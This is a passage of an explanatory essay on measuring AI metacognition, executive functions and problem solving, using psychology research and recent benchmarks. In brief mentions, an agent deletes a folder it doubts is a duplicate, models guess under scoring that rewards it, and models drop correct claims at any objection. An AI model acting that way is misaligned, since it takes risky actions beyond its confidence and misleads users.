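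Sensitivity measured this way also tends to rise as the task gets easier for the person doing it, so a skilled person can look more self-aware than an unskilled one. Psychologists correct for this with a measure called meta-d'. It is based on d', which describes how well someone can tell two alternatives apart, for example when judging which of two circles contains more dots. If a person's confidence ratings made full use of the information behind each choice, how informative they are could be predicted from d'. Psychologists calculate meta-d' in reverse, by finding the d' that would produce the person's actual ratings under that assumption.

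Dividing meta-d' by d' gives a person's metacognitive efficiency. If someone has a d' of 1.5, but their confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal judge with a d' of 0.75, their efficiency is 0.5. The method suits questions with two possible answers, so testers would have to adapt it to score an essay or a computer program.

### Seeing well and judging badly

In *Relating Introspective Accuracy to Individual Differences in Brain Structure* (2010), Fleming, Weil and colleagues asked 32 healthy people which of two brief displays contained a patch with stronger contrast, and how confident they were. A computer kept adjusting the contrast so that everyone got about 71% right. Their metacognitive sensitivity, or how well their confidence tracked their accuracy, still ranged from 0.55 to 0.75, where 0.5 means confidence is no guide to accuracy and 1 means it is a perfect guide. These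 differences were fairly stable, since scores from two halves of each person's answers correlated at 0.69.

People with higher sensitivity tended to have more grey matter in the right anterior prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead. Grey matter there was not significantly related to performance on the visual task, but the experiment was designed to keep performance nearly equal, which left little variation to explain. The sample was also small for this kind of research. In 2022 Scott Marek and colleagues estimated that finding reliable links between brain scans and behaviour often requires thousands of people.

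Studies of patients give more direct evidence that the area matters. Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, tested people who had had brain surgery for tumours or epilepsy. In one task, the patients saw two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds and chose the one with more dots. In the other, they studied 50 words, then saw a series of word pairs and picked the word they had studied from each. They rated their confidence after every choice and completed 200 trials of each task.

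| Group | People | Dots: right | Dots: efficiency | Words: efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior prefrontal damage | 7 | 65.9% | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| Temporal lobe damage | 11 | 65.6% | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| No damage | 19 | 64.6% | 0.88 | 1.09 |

The prefrontal patients judged the dots as accurately as everyone else on trials of about the same difficulty, and their average confidence was similar. But their confidence predicted much less reliably whether they were right. This is good evidence that evaluating an answer is at least partly separate from producing it, although there were only seven patients and their damage extended into neighbouring areas.

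The same patients judged their memory for words normally, so metacognition may be several abilities. Fleming and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show the opposite pattern in other patients, so judging perception may just be harder than judging memory. They think this is unlikely because the two tasks made similar demands.

Other patients can make some judgements about their memory accurately but not others. According to the review *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, people with Korsakoff's syndrome are worse than other people with amnesia at judging whether they would recognise an answer they can't currently recall (their "feeling of knowing"), even when both groups recognise equally many items. People with damage to another prefrontal area had the same difficulty but could still judge their confidence accurately. If AI systems are similarly uneven, a test of only how sure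 they are about trivia would leave much of their metacognition unmeasured.

### Making the system bet

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. zxsimon, who began by working on metacognition and later won a prize for the executive-function games called Turn Bench, doubted this approach for two reasons. The number may be a by-product of how the model learned to write, unconnected to anything else it does. Even if the number is accurate, the model may not use it when it acts. For example, an agent could report only 60% confidence that a folder is a duplicate and then delete the folder anyway.

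zxsimon's alternative comes from the economic theory of revealed preference, which treats what people buy as a better guide to what they want than what they say. The model can answer a question or abstain, and it wins or loses money depending on the result. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs 3 and abstaining earns nothing. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

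*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 3 = 4*p* − 3.

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than 0.75, so the model should answer when it is more than 75% sure. A penalty of 1 point would lower the threshold to 50%, and a penalty of 9 would raise it to 90%. A model that answers a question when the penalty is 3 but abstains when it is 9 is therefore between 75% and 90% sure.

If the three imaginary systems from earlier answered every question in this game, each would score 70 − 90 = −20 points. But System B would answer only the 60 questions it was 90% sure about, and score 54 − 18 = 36. System A, at 70% confidence on everything, would always abstain and score 0. System C's confidence never falls below 90%, so it would answer every question and score −20. A system needs both sensitivity and calibration to do well.

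The method assumes that the model chooses rationally to maximize its average score, regardless of risk. A risk-averse model might abstain at 85% confidence, so the test would underestimate its confidence. Testers could check for this by offering the same payoffs for a bet that a die won't land on six. The chance of winning is 83%, so a model that declines is either avoiding risk or miscalculating. People would need the same check, because they often weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

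Testers could also ask a question many times and treat the consistency of the answers as a sign of confidence, since Kelly and colleagues found that models can get a question right once and wrong the next time. But a system can also give the same wrong answer every time.

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), Christopher Ackerman used games in which models had to act on their confidence. In one, a model could answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate. Leading models released since early 2024 showed some ability to use their confidence, but it was limited and depended on the context.

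### Tests from the competition

According to nocode.tech, GAUGE, which tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty, won a prize in the Kaggle competition. *Prajna-Bench* (raman369ai, 2026), an entry in the metacognition track, tested seven models on 100 questions each, in three separate runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest (0.58), followed by GPT-5.4 (0.53), and Gemma-3-27B scored lowest (0.30). Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the maximum confidence of 100 on 27% of questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never did. These figures need to be read alongside accuracy, because complete confidence isn't a fault on an easy question.

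*The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) presents five tests of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The tests also have a leaderboard on Kaggle. Oliveira warns in the subtitle that they are "not a validated metacognition scale". That caution is reasonable, because calibration is only one of the framework's ten metacognitive sub-abilities.

### How often models guess

AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge and allows models to decline to answer. It is one of the tests in the main index described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The firm also reports what it calls a hallucination rate, the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it guesses instead of declining:

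rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined).

Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, published in November, gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

These differences are large, but a high rate doesn't necessarily mean poor self-knowledge. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong and declines 8, for a rate of 60%. Another gets 40 right and 6 wrong and declines 54, for a rate of 10%. Both are right on 87% of the questions they attempt. The original 2025 version of AA-Omniscience added a point for each right answer and subtracted one for each wrong answer, so the first model would score 68 and the second 34, despite the first model's much higher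 rate.

Reporting several figures gives a fuller picture. The FACTS test of factual recall, like SimpleQA Verified, also considers accuracy on attempted questions alone, according to The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*. This doesn't show whether the model was right to decline the other questions, but testers could find out by making it guess the answers. If it got 5% of them right, declining was sensible, whereas 60% would mean it had underestimated its own accuracy.

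A model may also guess even when it estimates that its answer is probably wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued that most tests encourage this by giving a wrong answer the same zero as "I don't know". Under that scoring, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than not answering. If such incentives cause the guessing, changing the stated penalty for wrong answers should change how often the model guesses. If it doesn't, the problem is more likely to be one of monitoring or control.

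### Noticing a mistake and fixing it

Control has received less attention than confidence. In 2025 Ken Tsui placed errors in the answers of 14 open models and the same errors in users' messages, then compared how often the models corrected them. The models corrected far fewer of the errors in their own answers, with an average shortfall of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error greatly reduced the shortfall, which suggests that the models could often fix the mistake but didn't start checking for it.

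Those models were not trained to reason at length before answering, and newer systems may well do better. zxsimon reports that Claude Code now often makes a claim, stops to look for evidence and then investigates properly. But zxsimon also complains of models that abandon a claim at the slightest objection, whether or not the objection is right. A test of error correction should include false objections to correct answers, because otherwise a system that accepts every objection would get full marks.

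Control also includes deciding when to stop gathering evidence. Hugging Face has a benchmark based on Eleusis, a card game in which players try to discover a secret rule. The model has to judge when it has enough evidence to commit to an answer. A model that commits too early may be overconfident or may have reasoned badly about the evidence, so testers would want to record its confidence at each step as well as its final answer.

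### Whether models can look inward

A system might predict its mistakes through introspection in the usual sense, by detecting something about its own internal state. It might instead reason, as any outsider could, that a question about an obscure artist's birthday is hard and that it will probably get it wrong.

In work presented in 2025, Felix Binder and colleagues compared the two explanations by training one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from examples. The first model's predictions were more accurate, which suggests that it had information that wasn't in the examples. But the advantage appeared only on fairly simple tasks.

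Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald found no such advantage in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They asked 21 open models which sentences were grammatical and which words were likely to come next, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the text. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than a very similar model's answers would. Binder's group trained its models to predict themselves and Song's group did not, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other.

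Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried a more direct method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He found the pattern of activity inside Claude corresponding to a concept, added that pattern while the model was doing something else, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported one when he had added nothing.

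Another of Lindsey's experiments tested what the framework calls source judgements. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude usually said it was an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activity, Claude more often accepted the word as its own. Its judgement seems to have depended partly on its earlier internal state, not just on whether the word fitted.

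Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated the injection experiment with large open models in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* (2026). They concluded that the models had some direct access to their internal states, but often detected that something was unusual without being able to identify it. When the models named the wrong concept, they tended to give common, concrete words such as "apple". These results support part of Lindsey's conclusion, but suggest that a correct name may sometimes be a lucky guess.

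Knowledge of one's own habits is another kind of self-knowledge. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of risky choices that never described the choices as risky, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. These descriptions were accurate, but the training may have changed both the models' behavior and their self-descriptions without one depending on the other.

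The framework can give credit for a correct prediction however the system reached it. People may not introspect very directly either; Fleming and colleagues mention a prominent view that people infer their confidence from cues, such as how quickly they decided. To test whether an AI system's confidence contains information that an outsider couldn't work out, testers could give another system the same questions and examples of the first system's past results, then ask it to predict which of the first system's answers will be wrong.

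## Executive functions

People rely on executive functions to reach a goal when habit isn't enough. Burnell and colleagues list six, and cooking dinner for friends can require all of them. The cook decides to serve at eight and sticks to it (goal setting and maintenance), then works out when to start each dish (planning). She leaves out the peanuts she always adds, because one guest is allergic (inhibitory control), and switches to a cold dish when the oven breaks (cognitive flexibility). The packet and the recipe give different soaking times for the noodles, so she decides which to follow (conflict resolution). She scales the quantities from four people to six in her head (working memory).

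Some executive functions are hard to separate in a test. A researcher quoted in PsyPost's *Advanced AI models suffer a near total collapse on classic psychology test* describes the Stroop task as a measure of both conflict resolution and inhibition. It is also unsettled which abilities belong in the category. Burnell and colleagues note that psychologists often count attentional control as an executive function. For the category as a whole, they cite a 2013 review by the psychologist Adele Diamond, who defined it more broadly than the framework does. Diamond treated inhibition, working memory and flexibility as the core executive functions, and planning, reasoning and problem solving as abilities that people build from them. On that view, reasoning and problem solving, which the framework lists as separate abilities, would count as executive functions.

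### Why working memory belongs here

Burnell and colleagues define working memory as holding information in mind and rearranging it. Saying the digits 5, 2, 9, 4 backwards requires working memory, while repeating them in order takes only storage. The researchers class working memory as an executive function because it coordinates several abilities to achieve a goal.

The definition requires a system to manipulate the information *internally*, and it isn't obvious what that means for a language model. A model that writes "4, 9, 2, 5" in its reasoning before it answers is doing something close to what a person does with pencil and paper. For a fair comparison, testers could either give people paper or make the model answer immediately.

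The digits stay in the model's context even without written reasoning, which makes simple storage easy. This may help explain why the seven models in *Strong Memory, Weak Control* mostly beat human norms on working memory tasks. Their high scores did not go with better performance on other executive tasks, such as the flanker test. In people, performance on the two kinds of task tends to be correlated, though not very closely.

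### Three abilities with something in common

The best-known evidence for that comes from *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* (2000), in which Akira Miyake, Naomi Friedman and colleagues gave 137 students nine tasks, three for each of three abilities.

| Ability | Tasks | What one of them requires |
|---|---|---|
| Updating | Letter memory, keep track, tone monitoring | Recalling the last four letters of a list of unknown length |
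| Shifting | Plus–minus, number–letter, local–global | Adding 3 to one number, subtracting 3 from the next, and so on |
| Inhibition | Antisaccade, stop-signal, Stroop | Looking away from a flash to catch an arrow on the other side |

Updating is close to what the framework calls working memory, and shifting is close to cognitive flexibility. Miyake's group used three tasks for each function because every task also measures other things. A student might do badly on the Stroop task because of slow colour naming, but that wouldn't affect the antisaccade task. The group used factor analysis to estimate what the three tasks have in common.

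The correlations between the estimated abilities were 0.63 for updating and inhibition, 0.56 for updating and shifting, and 0.42 for shifting and inhibition. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two abilities have in common, so these pairs share about 40%, 31% and 18% of their variation. A model with three unrelated abilities fitted the scores badly, and so did a model with only one. The group used "unity and diversity" to mean that the abilities overlap a good deal but are not the same.

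Later research has supported the general idea better than the three factors. Friedman and Miyake adopted a model with one ability common to all nine tasks, plus factors specific to updating and to shifting. They found nothing specific to inhibition once they had accounted for the common ability. In 2018 Justin Karr and colleagues reviewed studies of 46 samples, totalling 9,756 people, and reanalysed data from some of them. No model fitted consistently. Among adults, the revised model did best, but it met the usual standards of fit only about 40% of the time. Karr's group suspected that journals had favoured small studies with neat results.

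That gives some support for scoring working memory and flexibility separately, but less for inhibition. Goal setting, planning and conflict resolution weren't among the three abilities. Burnell and colleagues cite the 2000 study only for inhibitory control, the part that has held up worst.

### Clever people who couldn't run errands

In 1991 Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with frontal-lobe damage from head injuries. The three patients did well on intelligence tests, and mostly well on the tests clinicians then used to detect frontal damage, but they had great trouble organising their daily lives.

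Shallice and Burgess sent their patients to a shopping street with a list of errands. They had to buy a few things (such as a loaf of brown bread), be at a certain place 15 minutes after starting, and find out four facts (such as the price of tomatoes). The rules included one against entering a shop without buying anything. Each errand was easy, but the patients worked less efficiently than healthy people and broke more rules.

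A second test, done at a desk, had six simple tasks, such as arithmetic and naming pictures. The patients had to do some of each in 15 minutes, which wasn't enough time to finish everything. They tended to spend too long on too few tasks.

Three patients are enough to show that this pattern exists, but too few to show how common it is. The errands also depend partly on prospective memory, since someone with a good plan can still forget the appointment. Still, an ordinary intelligence test would not have detected the problem, because the examiner usually presents one item at a time and explains what to do with it, and so does most of the organising.

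### Sorting cards by a rule that changes

Clinicians more often use the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The cards show shapes that differ in colour, form and number. The person sorts them by an unstated rule, such as colour, and learns only whether each choice is right. After ten correct choices in a row, the rule changes without warning. Continuing to sort by the old rule is called perseveration. Brenda Milner reported in 1963 that it was especially common in people who had lost tissue from the upper and outer parts of the frontal lobes.

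In Miyake's study, students who perseverated less on the card-sorting test tended to be better at shifting. But the test also requires working out a rule from feedback, which is a kind of fluid reasoning. María Roca and colleagues found in 2010 that weaker fluid reasoning fully explained why people with frontal lobe damage did worse than others at card sorting, but not why they did worse at dividing their time between several jobs. Their difficulty dividing time is therefore better evidence than their difficulty sorting cards that executive functions are separate from problem solving.

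In 2025 Guangfu Hao and colleagues gave the card test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the cards were described in text and the models could reason step by step, they matched or beat people. They did worse under other conditions, such as when the cards were shown as pictures. The high scores are hard to interpret because the test is famous. The models may have been trained on descriptions of it that reveal that the rule will change, which people taking the test aren't supposed to know.

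### The Tower of Hanoi and an argument about collapse

The Tower of Hanoi is the classic test of planning. The player has to move a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To free the largest disc, the player must first move all the others to the spare peg, and afterwards move them all again to put them back on top. If M(n) is the number of moves for n discs, then

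M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1.

Solving the Tower of Hanoi sometimes requires moving a disc away from its final position, so the player has to resist the move that looks like progress. That may be why success at the puzzle correlated with inhibition in Miyake's study, and not with any obvious measure of looking ahead.

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They compared models that reason at length before answering, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, with similar models that don't. Reasoning gave no advantage on the smallest puzzles. It helped on medium ones, but on large ones every model's accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although their output limits allowed more. Giving them the procedure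 for solving the Tower of Hanoi made little difference.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen's reply to the Apple group, listed Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen later explained that it had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but two of its objections deserved an answer. One was that the models had to print every move and were running out of room. The other was that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Under the rules, six or more pairs of travellers cannot all cross in a boat that holds three, so the Apple group had marked models wrong for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles.

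Assuming that each move takes ten tokens to print gives a rough check of the objection about room. The last column shows how often a model would complete the whole puzzle if it had a 99.9% chance of making each move correctly.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

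The models could write up to about 64,000 tokens, which was too few for the thirteen-disc solution. The ten-disc solution should have fitted, unless a model listed the moves several times while reasoning, but accuracy had already fallen to zero by ten discs. The limit therefore explains only part of the collapse. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they repeated the experiment in smaller steps and found that models still had trouble at around eight discs. However, the models could solve river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed.

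None of this shows much about planning. Someone who knows the procedure can solve a ten-disc puzzle without planning, but they have to keep their place for 1,023 moves. Losing it is still an executive failure, but of working memory or goal maintenance. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues removed the need for a model to keep track by splitting a 20-disc puzzle into single moves. For each move, they called a model several times with the current position and the procedure, and the calls voted on what to do. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Under the framework, the whole system would get credit for this, although the surrounding program kept track of the position for the model.

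### Games whose goals change halfway

Turn Bench, which won a prize in the executive functions track of the Kaggle competition, uses much smaller puzzles. zxsimon, who built it with a partner, wanted games with simple rules and one clearly best strategy, so that a loss would indicate a bad decision rather than a hard game. There are eight versions, each with 100 scenarios.

Four of the versions are farm games. Each turn, the player either gathers resources by hand or builds a farm that will later produce them automatically. The goal changes partway through the game.

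Suppose a player in a game can either gather 2 gold a day or build a farm, which takes 6 days and then yields 5 gold a day. The player needs 30 gold by the end of day 12. Gathering would bring in only 24, while the farm would yield exactly 30, so the player starts building. After day 3, the goal changes to 8 gold by the end of day 7. If the player finishes the farm, it will produce for one day and yield 5 gold, which isn't enough. Four days of gathering would bring in exactly 8, so the player can win only by abandoning the farm immediately.

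In one game, Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this was "a critical mistake" and that it should have gathered gold from the start, but then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building. It had identified the error, which the framework counts as metacognition, but did not act on it. This resembles goal neglect, a term that John Duncan and colleagues used in 1996 for people, some with frontal damage, who could state a task's requirement but still disregarded it. The likeness may be superficial, because Haiku gave a reason for continuing, and acting on a bad reason is different from neglecting a goal.

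A player can also lose a farm game by miscalculating on the first day, as some models did. Testers who want to measure flexibility should therefore count only the games that a model began correctly. They could also start a fresh model on day 4 with a half-built farm. If it abandoned the farm and the original model didn't, the original model would have had trouble abandoning its own plan rather than doing the arithmetic.

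The other four versions are battle games in which each side has three creatures. The player has to discover by trial which creatures are strong against which others, and in some versions these strengths reverse midway. Qwen3-30B found an ideal match on its third turn, then spent about ten turns checking the others again. It committed just after the strengths had reversed, and it stuck with its choice. zxsimon reads this as a failure of both working memory and flexibility. Poor judgement about when to stop exploring would explain the repeated checking just as well.

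To save computing costs, the program ends a farm game with a win as soon as a model switches to the right strategy. This probably distorts the scores very little, because models that switched almost always went on to win. But the farm games therefore test the decision to switch and hardly test whether a model sticks to it. The only human comparison comes from the five people mentioned earlier, who found the battle games easy.

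### Schedules and alternating rules

Another entry in the track tests planning with staff rotas. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* explains that a conventional program calculates the best possible rota, and a model's rota earns between 0 and 100 points when compared with it. This scoring avoids the all-or-nothing marking of the Apple experiment. The program also generates new rotas each time, so a model can't recite a known solution.

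| Model | Small rotas | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 |
| Average of all models | 81.5 | 58.3 | 28.6 |

The rotas range from 105 slots to 3,360. A model might do badly on the largest because it can't plan that far or because it makes slips in such a long answer. Asking it to copy out a finished rota of the same size would help distinguish these causes. Claude's score fell far less than GPT-5.4's between the medium and large rotas, so the two models may be failing for different reasons. There are no human scores, and few people would attempt 3,360 slots without software. Letting the model use software would defeat the purpose of the test, just as letting it search would in a memory test.

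gedp's *ExProf-Bench* covers more of the category. It adapts clinical tests, including a descendant of Shallice and Burgess's six jobs, and has scores for 33 models. The task that separated the models most requires them to alternate between two sets of rules. GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.95 on it and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B only 0.40, which gedp takes as evidence that size doesn't predict executive control. On the card-selection problems in the reasoning tests, though, the larger model had done much better than the smaller one.

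The scoring could penalise a model for thinking aloud, because an answer fails if the model makes an error and then visibly corrects it. DeepSeek-R1 came second to last partly because the marking program misread its reasoning. gedp also left a Stroop-like task out of the total, arguing that language models aren't susceptible to that kind of interference and score about 50% by chance. But the models averaged 94% on the task, and many of the open models that Hou and colleagues tested did show Stroop interference.

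No one has given the questions to people either. gedp compares the models with norms from 1,637 adults on the BRIEF-2A, a questionnaire on which people rate everyday behaviour. But a person's rating of how often they lose track of a task can't be converted into a score for alternating between two rules.

### How long a task can be

Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long, multi-step tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures success on such tasks with a "time horizon". It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For example, if the curve passes through 80% for four-hour tasks and 20% for 64-hour tasks, the horizon is 16 hours, because METR's curve is symmetrical on a scale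 where each step doubles the time.

METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its tasks, mostly about software, were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and the best now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

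A system with very poor planning could hardly do this, so the result suggests that executive functions work adequately in at least this kind of task, but it doesn't measure how good they are. Toby Ord pointed out in 2025 that METR's earlier results roughly fitted a constant risk of failure per unit of task time. On that assumption, a one-hour horizon means a 50% risk of failure per hour, and a 27-hour horizon means about 2.5%. Better planning would lower the risk, but so would knowing more about the software or writing code with fewer bugs. Longer tasks also tend to be harder, so a model may fail at a two-day task because of one step it could never have done.

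Shallice and Burgess had already avoided this problem by making every step easy. Testers could give a system eight office errands one at a time, then all together with a few rules and a deadline. If it completed each separate errand 98% of the time, it should complete all eight about 85% of the time (0.98⁸). If it completed all eight only 50% of the time, it would have the same trouble as the patients in the shopping street, and more knowledge of software wouldn't help.

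## Problem solving

Solving a problem often means finding the steps before taking them, unlike running an errand such as buying bread, where the steps are already known. Burnell and colleagues say this composite ability relies heavily on planning, reasoning and learning from the information at hand, and they list five things it requires.

Suppose a man wants to fell a tree on level ground, and the tree can only fall toward a shed 17 metres away.

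| Step | What he does | Main abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Represent the problem | Realises that he needs to know whether the tree is taller than 17 metres | Perception |
| Retrieve knowledge | Recalls that upright objects cast shadows in proportion to their heights | Memory |
| Set sub-goals | Decides to find the proportion with a stick, then the tree's height | Executive functions |
| Plan the actions | Arranges to measure both shadows quickly, before the sun moves | Executive functions |
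| Carry out the plan | Finds that a 1.5-metre stick casts a 2-metre shadow and the tree a 24-metre one, so the tree is 24 × 1.5 / 2 = 18 metres tall and would hit the shed | Reasoning; generation |

Someone could know the rule about shadows, plan well and multiply correctly, yet never think of using the tree's shadow. Testers could check for this failure by offering a hint. If a system solves the problem only after being told to "look at the shadows", it had the necessary knowledge and skills but didn't combine them on its own.

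The framework describes five types of problem solving.

| Type | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Finding patterns and using them on unfamiliar problems | Working out the rules of a game by playing it |
| Mathematical | Applying mathematical concepts and techniques | Proving that there is no largest prime number |
| Algorithmic | Solving logical problems with step-by-step procedures | Writing a program that finds the shortest delivery route |
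| Common sense | Applying everyday knowledge of time, space, causes and objects | Getting a sofa round a bend in the stairs |
| Knowledge discovery | Producing new hypotheses, experiments and solutions in science | Designing an experiment to find out why a crop is failing |

Common sense also appears under memory. Knowing that unsupported objects fall is semantic memory, while using that knowledge to load a van safely is problem solving. A test of common-sense problem solving needs situations unusual enough that the system can't just recall the answer.

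### Fluid intelligence and one brain network

Burnell and colleagues' source for fluid reasoning is a 1943 article by the psychologist Raymond Cattell, who divided general intelligence into fluid and crystallised ability. Fluid ability is the capacity to see relations between things, familiar or not. It grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallised ability consists of habits that people needed fluid ability to form but can now apply without fresh insight. For example, a child may have to work out that four rows of six make 24, while most adults know it from memory.

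Researchers long disagreed about which brain injuries reduce fluid intelligence, because comparisons of people with frontal damage and people with damage elsewhere gave conflicting results. In 2010 Alexandra Woolgar, John Duncan and colleagues studied a more specific set of regions, called the multiple-demand network. Imaging had shown that these frontal and parietal areas become active during many kinds of demanding task. Among 80 people with damage to various parts of the cortex, only damage within this network predicted a loss of fluid intelligence. A 2018 study by Woolgar, Duncan and others found that damage to the brain's language network did not predict such a loss.

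This makes "composite" a slightly awkward label, at least for fluid reasoning. If fluid reasoning depends on one network, it might be as basic in people as memory or attention. But the same network is also active in tasks that require attention and working memory. Damage to it could therefore weaken several basic abilities, and with them any composite ability that relies on them. The lesion studies don't show which explanation is right.

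A 2017 experiment by Duncan and colleagues suggests more specifically that people with low fluid intelligence struggle mainly with dividing a problem into parts, the third step in felling the tree. They did badly on pattern puzzles that become trivial once split into parts, but improved greatly when the layout helped them make the split. The framework assigns dividing a problem to executive functions, so someone who has trouble with it would probably get low scores for both abilities.

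### A puzzle made of coloured squares

The best-known test of fluid reasoning in AI systems is ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Here is a miniature version with a single row, in which B, R and G stand for blue, red and green squares.

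| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | B – – – R | – – – B R |
| Example 2 | R – – B – | R B – – – |
| Example 3 | B – G – R | – B G – R |
| Question | R – G – B | ? |

The blue square slides towards the red one until something blocks it, so the answer is "R – G B –". None of the examples shows a green square blocking a move to the left, so the solver has to combine the second and third examples. Real puzzles use larger grids and more colours, and their rules are usually harder to spot.

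There is limited evidence that people find the puzzles as easy as they are supposed to. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of the first version and together solved all of them, but two people are too few to be a representative sample. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, cites a separate study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles.

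For the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the developers kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved, with up to ten people trying each. That doesn't guarantee that most people can solve them. If only 30% of people could solve a certain puzzle, the chance that at least two out of ten would do so is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ − 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ ≈ 85%.

"Humans can solve 100%" means that each puzzle was solved by some people. A typical person might score much lower on the whole set, and the framework's percentiles depend on how typical people do.

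AI systems have now nearly mastered both versions. The *Results* page of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first and 95.8% on the second. The foundation also holds a contest for systems that run offline. Faisal reports that the contest's winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to Yi-Chia Chen's 91.25% in the results of 4 December 2026.

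A much smaller system in the contest shows why such scores should be interpreted carefully. It had 76 million weights and its developers trained it from scratch, yet it scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A system that can do little except solve grid puzzles can therefore score higher on them than the previous year's winner, although the two scores come from different sets of puzzles.

### Games that don't explain themselves

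The third version replaces puzzles with games. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes unfamiliar, turn-based environments in which the player has to explore and infer the goal. The player receives a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a set of allowed actions, but no rules or stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the player has to move around to discover which shapes are guards, what they do and where the exit is.

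The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on both whether a system finishes and how many actions it takes. ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines the baseline for each level as the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If anyone failed a level, a system that matches its baseline therefore did better than the median of everyone who tried.

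Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the two leading models scored 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively, in a spring test. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher in September, though its score depended heavily on which of ARC Prize's two harnesses it used.

The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work. The table includes later results that Faisal reports from December. The foundation's results page doesn't name the harness used for Fable's higher score, but it was presumably the adapter.

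| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable beats GPT-6.2 Astra with one harness and loses to it with the other, so the table doesn't show which model is better at fluid reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's detailed results suggest that memory explains much of the gap between harnesses. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning-effort setting, including none. With the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the same games. Keeping its earlier work seems to have helped Astra more than extra reasoning did.

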